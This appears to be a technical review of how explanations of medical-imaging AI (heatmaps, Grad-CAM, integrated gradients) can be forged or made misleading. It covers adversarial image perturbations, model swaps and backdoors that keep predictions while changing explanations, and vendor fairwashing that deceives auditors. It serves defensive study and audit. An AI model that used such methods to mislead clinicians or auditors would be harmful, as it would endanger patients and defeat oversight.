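# Security risks of relying on AI explanations in medical imaging and other high-stakes decisions

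## How explanations are used in medical imaging and who might attack them

Software that reads medical images usually contains a neural network, a model with millions of adjustable numbers that a developer sets by training it on labelled scans. The network calculates a finding from an image, such as the probability of pneumonia, but no doctor could follow the calculation as a line of reasoning. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore developed methods that add an explanation, such as a heatmap over the scan or a sentence of text. An explanation is any output that a system offers as the reason for its finding. Clinicians, auditors and regulators may treat it as evidence that the finding is sound, which gives attackers a reason to target it. An attacker can falsify an explanation without changing the finding, build a model whose explanations deceive an auditor, or search explanations for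 private data.

For example, a model might output "pneumonia" for a chest radiograph, and the viewing software would mark the lower part of the right lung in red.

A clinician would infer that something in that part of the lung produced the finding, and would look there again. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes this use, in which a doctor who knows which part of an image led to a recommendation can allow for the model's weaknesses. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of qualitative studies, found that people consider explanations crucial particularly when the AI's result differs from the clinician's own judgement.

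The model's developer would read the same patch as a sign that the network has learned to recognise diseased lung rather than something that merely accompanies pneumonia in the training data. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Aktas, 2026) describes chest radiograph models that relied on signs of a portable scanner to detect pneumonia, and others that detected pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) from the drain a doctor had inserted to treat it. A red patch on the drain would show the developer that the model was relying on the treatment to detect the disease.

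A hospital buyer who sees a saliency map might conclude that the product reaches its answers for medical reasons and that staff will be able to catch its mistakes. Some practices already use these maps for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. A regulator might take the highlighted patch as a sign that the manufacturer has made the model's decisions open to inspection. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents explainability as an aid to compliance and audit, although the legal duties are narrower than that suggests.

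The patch alone supports none of these conclusions. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) describe the expectation behind them, that explanations will win health workers' trust and make the model's decisions transparent. As the title indicates, they think current methods do not meet that expectation. The conclusions a heatmap can support depend on which calculation the software used to produce it.

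### The main kinds of explanation

Most explanations in medical imaging are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them after the developer has trained the model. The most familiar type is the saliency map, a heatmap that shows how much each part of an image supposedly influenced the prediction.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described a simple version, the input gradient. Let $S_c(I)$ be the network's score for class $c$ (here, pneumonia) on image $I$. The score is a complicated function of the pixels, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

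$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each element of $w$ corresponds to one pixel, and for a grey-scale radiograph the saliency map shows the absolute value of each element, $M_{ij} = |w_{ij}|$. A bright point marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the pneumonia score a lot. The map therefore measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which readers easily mistake for how much each pixel contributed to the score.

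Sundararajan and colleagues show the difference with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns no importance to the function's only input, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, when the score for a radiograph has levelled off, a gradient map may assign little importance to the shadow responsible for a confident finding.

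Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the actual image $x$. With $F$ for the network's output, the attribution to pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero along the second half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions over all pixels sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness. How this total is divided among the pixels depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel. Air looks dark on a radiograph, so a region of trapped air may receive almost no attribution even when the air is the finding.

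Grad-CAM, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced, works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of small filters, and the last of these layers holds a set of feature maps $A^k$, each a small grid recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. With $y^c$ for the class score and $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

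The weight $\alpha_k^c$ measures how much the score would rise, on average, if pattern $k$ became stronger. The software adds the weighted maps, uses ReLU to discard the places that count against the class, and stretches the grid to the size of the scan. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used a chest X-ray network whose feature maps measure 7 by 7. A Grad-CAM map from that network holds 49 numbers before it is stretched, and the stretching produces the smooth outline of the red patch.

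Other methods do not use gradients. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides patches of the image in many combinations, records the prediction each time, and fits a simple model to the results. Durak and colleagues warn that LIME's output can change with the settings. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit to calculate each feature's contribution across many combinations of features. A counterfactual explanation shows what the scan would have to look like for the model to reach a different finding. Similar-case explanations show earlier scans beside the new one. Some networks make the prediction itself by comparing the scan with stored prototypes, so the explanation is part of the model rather than post-hoc.

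Written rationales come from vision-language models, which process images and text together. In Kayser and colleagues' system, the network first predicts a finding, and a text generator then produces a sentence from that finding and the image features. The generator learned to do this from sentences in real radiology reports.

Clinicians see only some of these types of explanation. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) examined 104 image-reading products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. The most common category was no explanation, largely because 59% of the products were triage tools, which flag urgent scans and place no marks on the image. The other products nearly always showed a location, such as a box or a heatmap. Five products described lesions in words, five gave measurements, one retrieved similar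 cases, and none offered counterfactuals. A detection product's box is often a direct output of the network, so experiments that defeat Grad-CAM do not necessarily apply to it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Suppose the network in the opening example predicted pneumonia from a marker that the portable scanner leaves in the corner of the image. A heatmap with that corner in red would be faithful but implausible, while one with the lower lung in red would be plausible but unfaithful. Durak and colleagues regard the plausible but unfaithful map as arguably more worrying, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking at it.

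Published evaluations often measure plausibility, meaning whether a heatmap highlights the areas a doctor would expect. For *PulmoX-Net*, a network that sorts chest radiographs into nine categories, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps and gave them a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. This score does not test whether the heatmaps show what the network used to classify the scans. It also covers only scans that the network classified correctly, although clinicians most need an informative heatmap when the network is wrong.

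Written rationales widen the gap between an explanation and the actual basis for a prediction. Training a text generator on radiologists' sentences rewards it for sounding like a radiologist, so it could fluently describe a lower-lobe opacity even when the prediction was based on something else.

It is also hard to prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every experimental test they could think of failed to separate faults in the model, faults in the explanation method, and artefacts from altering the image for the test. An unexpected red patch in the corner of a heatmap could therefore mean that the model relies on that corner or that the map is wrong. This ambiguity helps attackers because their tampering may be mistaken for an ordinary fault.

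### What an attacker can change

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Noppel and Wressnegger group attacks on post-hoc explanations by whether the attacker manipulates the input, the model or the whole system.

In input manipulation, the attacker replaces a scan $x$ with a slightly different scan $\tilde{x}$, keeping the distance $d(x,\tilde{x})$ below a small limit $\epsilon$. The distance may be a sum of pixel changes or a measure closer to human vision, such as the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. This small, calculated change is called an adversarial perturbation. Some attackers can change only one patch of the image, and some need a single perturbation that works on every scan.

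Model manipulation means altering the network's weights or substituting another network. Here the limit applies to behaviour over many scans. The altered model $\tilde{F}$ must either be nearly as accurate on test data as the original $F$,

$$\mathrm{acc}(F) - \mathrm{acc}(\tilde{F}) \le \epsilon,$$

or agree with it on nearly every input, errors included. These conditions amount to a description of an acceptance test. A hospital that checks a new version by its accuracy alone would let such a model through. The attacker can also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the image.

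System manipulation covers everything else in the pipeline, including the code that computes the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that the attacker can then trivially preserve the original predictions by keeping the original model for them and taking the explanations from another source.

System manipulation also includes altering an explanation before it reaches the reader, though this has little in common with the attacks in the technical literature. A heatmap travels to the reading workstation like any other file, and someone who can overwrite it there needs no knowledge of neural networks. By contrast, Pachl, Langer and colleagues surveyed over 70 publications in *A View on Vulnerabilites* and found that most attacks on explanations assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method.

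An attacker may also read explanations without changing anything. Pachl and colleagues treat this as a separate category, in which the attacker uses explanations to design a better attack on the predictions or to extract private information about the model and the patients whose data went into it. A faithful explanation is probably more useful to such an attacker than an unfaithful one, so a hospital cannot solve both problems simply by making its explanations more accurate.

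### Who might do it, and why

An outsider who breaks into a hospital network may well reach the image archive or the display software without obtaining the model's weights. Swapping a heatmap is then easier than computing a subtle perturbation. The motive could be to extort money, harm a particular patient or discredit a product. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) points out that a forged explanation attributing decisions to race, for example, would make a model look untrustworthy even if its outputs had not changed.

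The published attacks assume access that insiders already have. Pachl and colleagues say that AI developers and malicious staff with access to the model are best able to carry out these attacks, but that a sophisticated end user might also be able to do so with available tools.

In a hypothetical imaging case, a fraudulent claimant wants a scan to show an injury that an insurer will pay for. If the insurer's reviewer looks at the heatmap as well as the finding, the claimant, or an accomplice who handles the image, has to make both support the claim. Pachl and colleagues describe a similar attack in finance, in which an attacker alters the weights of a fraud-detection network so that its explanations make fraudulent transactions look normal.

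The vendor is a harder case because it does not need to break into anything. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, where the provider and recipient of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. They count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree", and their example is a company that works closely with doctors on a system for detecting skin cancer. That seems right when the explanation is for a doctor treating a patient, but less obviously so when it is for an auditor who might find that the system performs worse on darker skin, since the company then has a reason to prefer the explanation that reveals least. Bordt and colleagues argue that the company could do this without forging anything, because post-hoc methods let a provider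 choose among many defensible explanations of the same decision, and an examiner could not detect the choice.

Deliberate deception of this kind is called fairwashing, which means presenting an acceptable explanation for a model whose decisions rest on unacceptable grounds. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews the theory, including a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

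### The explanation as a separate target

A system that explains its findings has two outputs, the finding and the explanation, and an attacker can manipulate them independently. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish three objectives. A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation but keeps the finding, which is possible because of the geometry of neural networks. An explanation-preserving attack changes the finding but keeps the heatmap, so the person reading the scan sees nothing odd. A dual attack changes both. Accuracy checks can't detect prediction-preserving attacks, because the findings don't change.

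The harm depends on whether the prediction is right and whether the explanation is sound (faithful to what the model used to make the prediction). The table shows the four combinations for the radiograph.

| Prediction | Explanation | What the clinician sees | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Pneumonia is present, and the patch marks the shadow that produced the score | Little for this patient; the clinician may check later cases less carefully |
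| Right | Misleading | Pneumonia is present, but the patch marks a place that played no part in the score | The clinician dismisses a correct finding, or examines or treats the wrong place; a shortcut may stay hidden |
| Wrong | Sound | There is no pneumonia, and the patch marks the skin fold or tube that produced the score | Needless treatment if nobody looks closely; otherwise the patch helps to expose the error |
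| Wrong | Misleading | There is no pneumonia, but the patch covers a believable area of lung | The error appears to have support; the patient gets the wrong treatment and the real illness waits |

A misleading explanation can cause harm even when the prediction is right. In an example from Pachl and colleagues, an attacker alters a CT scan so that the highlighted region moves while the diagnosis of cancer stays the same, and the radiologist chooses the wrong site for a biopsy. Vadillo and colleagues warn that a misleading explanation could also lead to a wrong treatment or prescription, and they include medical diagnosis among the tasks where the explanation can matter more than the classification.

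An attacker who wants to get an error past a human check will naturally aim for a wrong prediction with a misleading explanation. Explanation-preserving attacks also produce this combination, because a heatmap that was faithful to the old finding now accompanies a new one. In a theoretical analysis without reader trials, Vadillo and colleagues expect the attacker's task to depend on the audience. Almost any error could fool a novice, while an expert would be fooled only in an ambiguous case, such as a scan with a second abnormality that the heatmap could reasonably point to. They also describe an attack that makes the model agree with a diagnosis the doctor has already got wrong, which removes the disagreement that might have prompted a second look.

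A sound explanation does not always protect the patient. If the network mistakes a collapsed section of lung for pneumonia, a faithful heatmap will fall on a real abnormality and make the wrong finding more persuasive. Kayser and colleagues tested something close to this by having 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays. Three radiologists had rated the explanations for clinical correctness, which is different from faithfulness. When a clinically accurate explanation accompanied a wrong AI finding, or a poor one accompanied a right finding, saliency maps lowered the readers' accuracy by 4.9% compared with no explanation. The researchers call an accurate explanation of a wrong finding "misleading", whereas the heatmap over the collapsed lung is classed as sound in the table above.

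## Why an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same

A prediction and its explanation come from two different calculations on the same network, so one can change while the other stays put. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, express the attacker's two routes, altering the image and altering the model, as pairs of conditions. Let $f$ be the model and $h(f,x)$ the explanation of its prediction on image $x$. For an altered image $x'$,

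$$f(x') \approx f(x), \qquad h(f,x') \neq h(f,x).$$

For an altered model $\tilde f$ and every image $x$ in the data,

$$\tilde f(x) \approx f(x), \qquad h(\tilde f,x) \neq h(f,x).$$

An attacker can change the explanation while keeping the prediction the same by altering the image, because networks compute strongly curved functions. Altering the model can have the same effect, because real data determine a model's behaviour in only a small part of the space of possible images.

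### Height and slope

A prediction depends on the height of a function at one point, and a gradient explanation depends on its slope there. A function of two features shows how far these can come apart:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_2), \qquad \nabla f = \big(1,\ \cos(100\,x_2)\big)$$

At $x_2=0$ the gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the two features look equally important and both seem to raise the score. At $x_2=\pi/100$, about 0.031, the gradient is $(1,-1)$, so the second feature now seems to lower the score. The score is the same at both points and rises by at most 0.01 between them. If $x_2$ were the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, this change would be about eight of the 255 steps on an 8-bit display.

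A saliency map of absolute values would not show this change of sign. Halfway along, however, the gradient is $(1,0)$, so the second feature disappears from the map, while the score has changed by 0.01.

The same thing happens with any ripple $a\sin(kx_2)$. Its height never exceeds $a$, but its slope reaches $ak$. If $a=1/k$, increasing $k$ makes the ripple arbitrarily small, while its slope still varies between 1 and −1 over ever shorter distances. The curvature grows with $k$, since the second derivative reaches $ak^2=k$, which is 100 in the example.

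Noppel (2026) argues similarly in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* that attributions can be forged because they have to approximate highly non-linear models. The gradient in the example is exact, but the slope at one point poorly describes a function whose slope changes so quickly.

The output of a network built with ReLU forms a surface of flat pieces joined at their edges. The output is continuous across an edge but its slope jumps, so a slight change to an image near an edge can move it onto a piece with a different gradient.

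Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this picture into a bound. All the images that receive exactly the same score form a surface in the space of possible images. For grey-scale images of 224 by 224 pixels, that space has 50,176 dimensions and the surface has 50,175. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface at every point, so its direction can change only as fast as the surface bends. Let $h(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface,

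$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\,C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface near $p$, and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two images. $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ is a parameter of softplus, a smooth substitute for ReLU with the formula $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows.

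The theorem holds for softplus networks and for two images with exactly equal scores. Both images must lie in a neighbourhood where the surface is connected and the gradient's length stays above some positive number. Because the bound grows with $\beta$, it gives no finite limit for an ordinary ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore propose computing explanations on a smoothed copy of the network.

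The bound is also only an upper limit on how far an explanation can move, and does not prove that any explanation moves that far. In the two-feature example, the largest curvature is 100 and the route along the curve of equal score is about 0.038 long, so the bound is about 3.8. The actual change is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. The explanations are vectors of length 1, which can never differ by more than 2, so a bound of 3.8 adds no restriction. Small pixel changes do not guarantee a low bound either, because two nearly identical images can be far apart along a winding surface of equal score.

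Experiments provide evidence that the functions computed by trained networks curve enough for an attack to work. For each of six explanation methods, Dombrowski and colleagues slightly altered 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, so that each one's heatmap would match that of an unrelated photograph. The resulting heatmaps closely resembled their targets, every picture kept its classification, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

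The six methods included integrated gradients, which the theorem does not cover. Integrated gradients would resist the attack in the two-feature example, because with a baseline of $(0,0)$ it attributes $0.01\sin(100x_2)$ to the second feature, which never exceeds $0.01$ in magnitude. But when a network's features interact, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so an attacker can still shift credit from one pixel to another. The experiments did not include Grad-CAM or any medical scans, though other researchers have since attacked radiographs.

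### Freedom away from the data

Suppose that $x_1$ measures the density of a shadow in the lung and $x_2$ the strength of a portable scanner's marker. Suppose also, unrealistically, that $x_1=x_2$ in all real data, because staff always scan the sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner. Then the model $f=x_1$, which uses only the shadow, gives the same output on every training and test scan as the model $f=x_2$, which uses only the marker, but their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their outputs would differ only on a scan where $x_1 \neq x_2$, such as a portable scan of a healthy patient.

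Many other models agree with these two. For any number $\lambda$, the model

$$f_\lambda = x_1 + \lambda(x_1-x_2)$$

makes the same predictions on real data, because the bracket is always zero there. Its gradient is $(1+\lambda,\,-\lambda)$. Whoever controls the model can choose $\lambda$, and with it the explanation.

This ambiguity can arise without an attacker. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 paper with a computer-checked proof, shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ are here. Retraining might replace the lung model with the marker model, and a faithful ranking would then reverse.

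Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, extended the argument to images. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real images differ from one another in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface $S$ of $d$ dimensions inside a space of $D$ dimensions, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. For a classifier $g$ with bounded slopes and any target heatmap $h^t$, there is then another classifier $\tilde g$ that agrees with $g$ everywhere on $S$ and satisfies

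$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_i(\tilde g,x)-h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D} \qquad \text{for all } x \in S,$$

once the explanations have been rescaled so that every entry lies between −½ and ½.

The proof works by counting directions. Real cases do not constrain the slope in the $D-d$ directions that lead away from the data, so $\tilde g$ can match the target there exactly. In the remaining $d$ directions the predictions fix the slope, and each direction adds a squared error of at most 1. Dividing the total squared error by $D$ gives the bound. The difficult part is proving that a smooth function with the chosen slopes exists when the data surface is curved.

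If radiographs of 50,176 pixels varied in 500 directions (an invented figure), the average squared error would be at most about 0.01. This bound is strong for a heatmap with colour all over it but weak for a sparse one. A map with 2% of its pixels at full strength and the rest blank has a mean square of 0.005, so a completely blank map would differ from it by less than the bound.

Anders and colleagues proved the theorem for the gradient, for the gradient multiplied by the input, and for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. Their simplest illustration is a bank's lending model with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the model without changing any real applicant's score, because that quantity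 is always zero. The weights become 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on tax. The explanation now highlights the applicant's finances, even though gender still dominates the decision.

An auditor who knew the tax rule could add the income and tax contributions together and see that they cancel, but no such formula describes which pixel patterns can occur in a chest radiograph.

The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but not that a network can be trained to approximate it. Anders and colleagues trained such networks on three datasets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects), using a heatmap shaped like the number 42 as the target. The structural similarity between the manipulated maps and the target was around 0.8, and classification accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated network produced the false map under three explanation methods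 (gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients).

Anders and colleagues also propose a remedy that follows from the proof, keeping only the part of the explanation that points along the data surface. Two models that agree on the data must agree in that part. When $x_1=x_2$, the projection turns both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(½,½)$. A forger can then no longer change the explanation while keeping the predictions the same. However, a developer looking for shortcuts can no longer distinguish a model that uses the lung from one that uses the marker. For high-dimensional images, Anders and colleagues describe finding the directions of the data surface as computationally demanding and challenging.

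### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can correctly infer from explanations that nobody has tampered with. In one example, the user wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted probability of disease. The user sees the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that a small change to the watermark changes the probability, or that it doesn't.

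Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity the probability of correctly rejecting it. Both are taken for the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any rule the user might apply to the attribution, the main theorem gives

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

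The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone. The theorem also requires a class of models whose outputs can vary freely away from the image in question, as those of reasonably sized ReLU networks can. Finally, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as an all-black image normally does.

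When a model has a single feature, with value 0 at the baseline and 1 in the image, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1)-f(0)$, whatever the function does in between. If that difference is 1, one model's score may rise early and be flat around the image, while another's may rise above $f(1)$ and be falling when it reaches the image. Both receive an attribution of 1, so a positive attribution does not show that increasing the feature would increase the score. An attribution of zero also does not show that the model ignores the feature, because the score can leave its baseline value, return to it at the image and be changing steeply there.

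The function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue for integrated gradients is an example of the flat case, because it levels off. The zero gradient there correctly reflects the effect of a small change from that point, but not how the score reached its present level. A clinician may need either piece of information, depending on the question, and a heatmap does not indicate which one it shows.

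The theorems leave several options open. The gradient reliably shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change, and most methods work on linear models. A user can also query the model directly. If the score cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, and the user wants to detect a response of at least $\varepsilon$ to changes of up to $\delta$ in one feature, then $n$ queries at random values never raise a false alarm and detect a response with probability at least

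$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. For a watermark of ten pixels that can each vary separately, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theory covers the worst case over all possible networks, so it may be a poor guide to the networks people actually train. They accept that the structure of real data or training could help, so they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they varied the features. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes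 did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

The image experiments tested individual pixels in small pictures of digits, clothes and objects, whereas a radiologist looks at a region. The main theorem extends to groups of features, so in principle it applies to regions too. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to groups can succeed, while attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features.

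### Broader claims in recent surveys

Some recent surveys claim more than these theorems prove. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite Bilodeau and colleagues for the claim that no attribution method can meet a short list of reasonable requirements, and conclude that disagreement between methods is "mathematically unavoidable". The original theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and it is about wrong inferences, not disagreement. Its proof constructs models on which all such methods give the same uninformative attribution. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, which is further evidence against the claim that disagreement is unavoidable.

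Explanation methods often disagree in practice, and one reason is that they can compare the input with different baselines. In Sarpong and Commey's example, $f=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, integrated gradients gives $(½,½)$ from a baseline of $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from a baseline of $(1,0)$. Both results are correct for the baseline used.

The same survey says that attacks on images can change attributions by an arbitrarily large amount, and it lists Grad-CAM among the affected methods. But Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem is about a gradient of length 1, which can change by at most 2. They also did not test Grad-CAM, so a hospital that uses it needs other evidence about whether its explanations can be manipulated.

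*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says Anders and colleagues proved that no axiomatic post-hoc method can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. Their theorem covers only three named methods, under an assumption about the data, and they also propose explanations that resist manipulation. The survey adds its own proposition about methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and concludes that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying a fair decision process. The proposition's proof relies on a model that behaves fairly on the points an auditor queries and unfairly on real cases, so it does not apply to an auditor who also queries real cases or can inspect the weights.

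### What the theory cannot settle

None of this shows how large the effect is in a working imaging model. The constant $C$ in the curvature bound depends on the weights, and the proof calculates it by multiplying the sizes of the weight matrices of successive layers. For a deep network, this product can easily be so large that the bound excludes nothing. Anders and colleagues' bound requires the number of directions in which radiographs vary, which nobody can determine from a scan. Real scans also contain noise, which spreads the data slightly in every direction and may reduce the freedom the theorem assumes.

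The theorems also do not establish whether an attacker could get the necessary access. Dombrowski and colleagues' method uses the network's derivatives and so needs access to the model, but Baniecki and Biecek cite later attacks that do not. Anders and colleagues' attack requires replacing the network, which a vendor could do in an ordinary software update.

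## Experiments that alter the image

To attack an explanation through the image, an attacker looks for a change to the pixels that alters the explanation, keeps the prediction and is too small for anyone to notice. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, were the first to set this out as an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the image, $\delta$ the change to its pixels, $f$ the predicted class and $h$ the explanation. With $D$ as a measure of the difference between two explanations, the attacker tries to solve

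$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad f(x+\delta)=f(x).$$

The first condition means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The second requires only that the predicted class stay the same. An attack could lower the probability of pneumonia from 95% to 60% and still count as a success if the predicted class remained "pneumonia".

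The mirror image of this problem is to change the prediction and hold the explanation still:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x).$$

These experiments use the prediction-preserving and explanation-preserving attacks described earlier. Prediction-preserving attacks exploit the strong curvature of the functions that networks compute. Explanation-preserving attacks can work even on a linear model, which has no curvature, because many tiny pixel changes can add up to reverse the prediction while the gradient map stays exactly the same.

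Ghorbani and colleagues altered 512 ImageNet photographs to try to change the heatmaps without changing the predicted labels. They tried to lower the scores of the most important pixels, shift the centre of the heatmap, or concentrate it in a region of their choice. The heatmaps could change dramatically while the label stayed the same. They also attacked a method that explains a prediction by identifying the training images that influenced it most. They tested this attack on a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers. The result matters for software that shows a clinician similar past cases, although none of the experiments used medical images.

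### Attacks on chest radiographs

The most detailed test of both problems on medical images is in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, published online by Zhang, Chao and colleagues in November 2023. They trained two networks on CheXpert, a public collection of chest radiographs from Stanford, to detect five findings: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The abstract gives a total of 191,229 radiographs, but nearly all were used for training and tuning, and the test set contained 202.

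The seven explanation methods were the input gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM (which adds fine detail to Grad-CAM) and XRAI (which scores whole regions).

In one test, Zhang and colleagues altered each radiograph to reverse the network's finding while keeping the heatmap similar. On one radiograph, the probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the maps still highlighted similar regions. Over the whole test set, the AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the network and the explanation method. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and at 0.01 patients without the condition almost always scored higher than patients with it. The average SSIM between the maps before and after the attack was 0.76 to 0.88.

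Reversing the order of the original scores would have produced an AUC of 0.12. The lower figures suggest that the alterations pushed each scan away from its true diagnosis, which an outside attacker would not always know.

In the other test, the target was a heatmap with a square in the top right-hand corner. The AUC stayed at 0.88 for both networks and all seven methods. The new maps had an SSIM of 0.65 to 0.94 with the target and 0.32 to 0.54 with the original maps. Grad-CAM matched the target least well, at 0.65, perhaps because its grid is too coarse to reproduce a sharp-edged square. The poorer match was not a sign of resistance, because Grad-CAM's maps also ended up furthest from the originals.

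In the corner test, some maps had an SSIM above 0.5 with the original even when the bright area had moved to the corner, presumably because large parts of both were blank. An SSIM of 0.76 in the reversal test therefore indicates less similarity than the 0-to-1 scale suggests, and a careful reader might see differences between two maps with that score.

Zhang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with another network, trained on a public dataset of 7,022 MRI images to classify brain tumours. They also warn that several saliency methods can agree on an image even when none is faithful to the prediction. Comparing a heatmap with one from a second method is therefore a weak check.

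### Prediction-saliency correlation

Zhang and colleagues propose a single number, the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC), to summarise how closely a map follows the prediction. For each image $i$, they measure how much the prediction changed, from $p_i$ to $p'_i$, and how much the saliency map changed, from $m_i$ to $m'_i$. Both measurements use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. The PSC is the Pearson correlation between the two measurements over all the images:

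$$\mathrm{PSC} = \mathrm{corr}_i\big(\mathrm{JSD}(p_i,p'_i),\ \mathrm{JSD}(m_i,m'_i)\big)$$

A PSC of 1 means the map's change increases linearly with the prediction's change, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Zhang and colleagues consider a PSC above 0.5 a high correlation. The highest average was 0.26 in the reversal test and 0.13 in the corner test.

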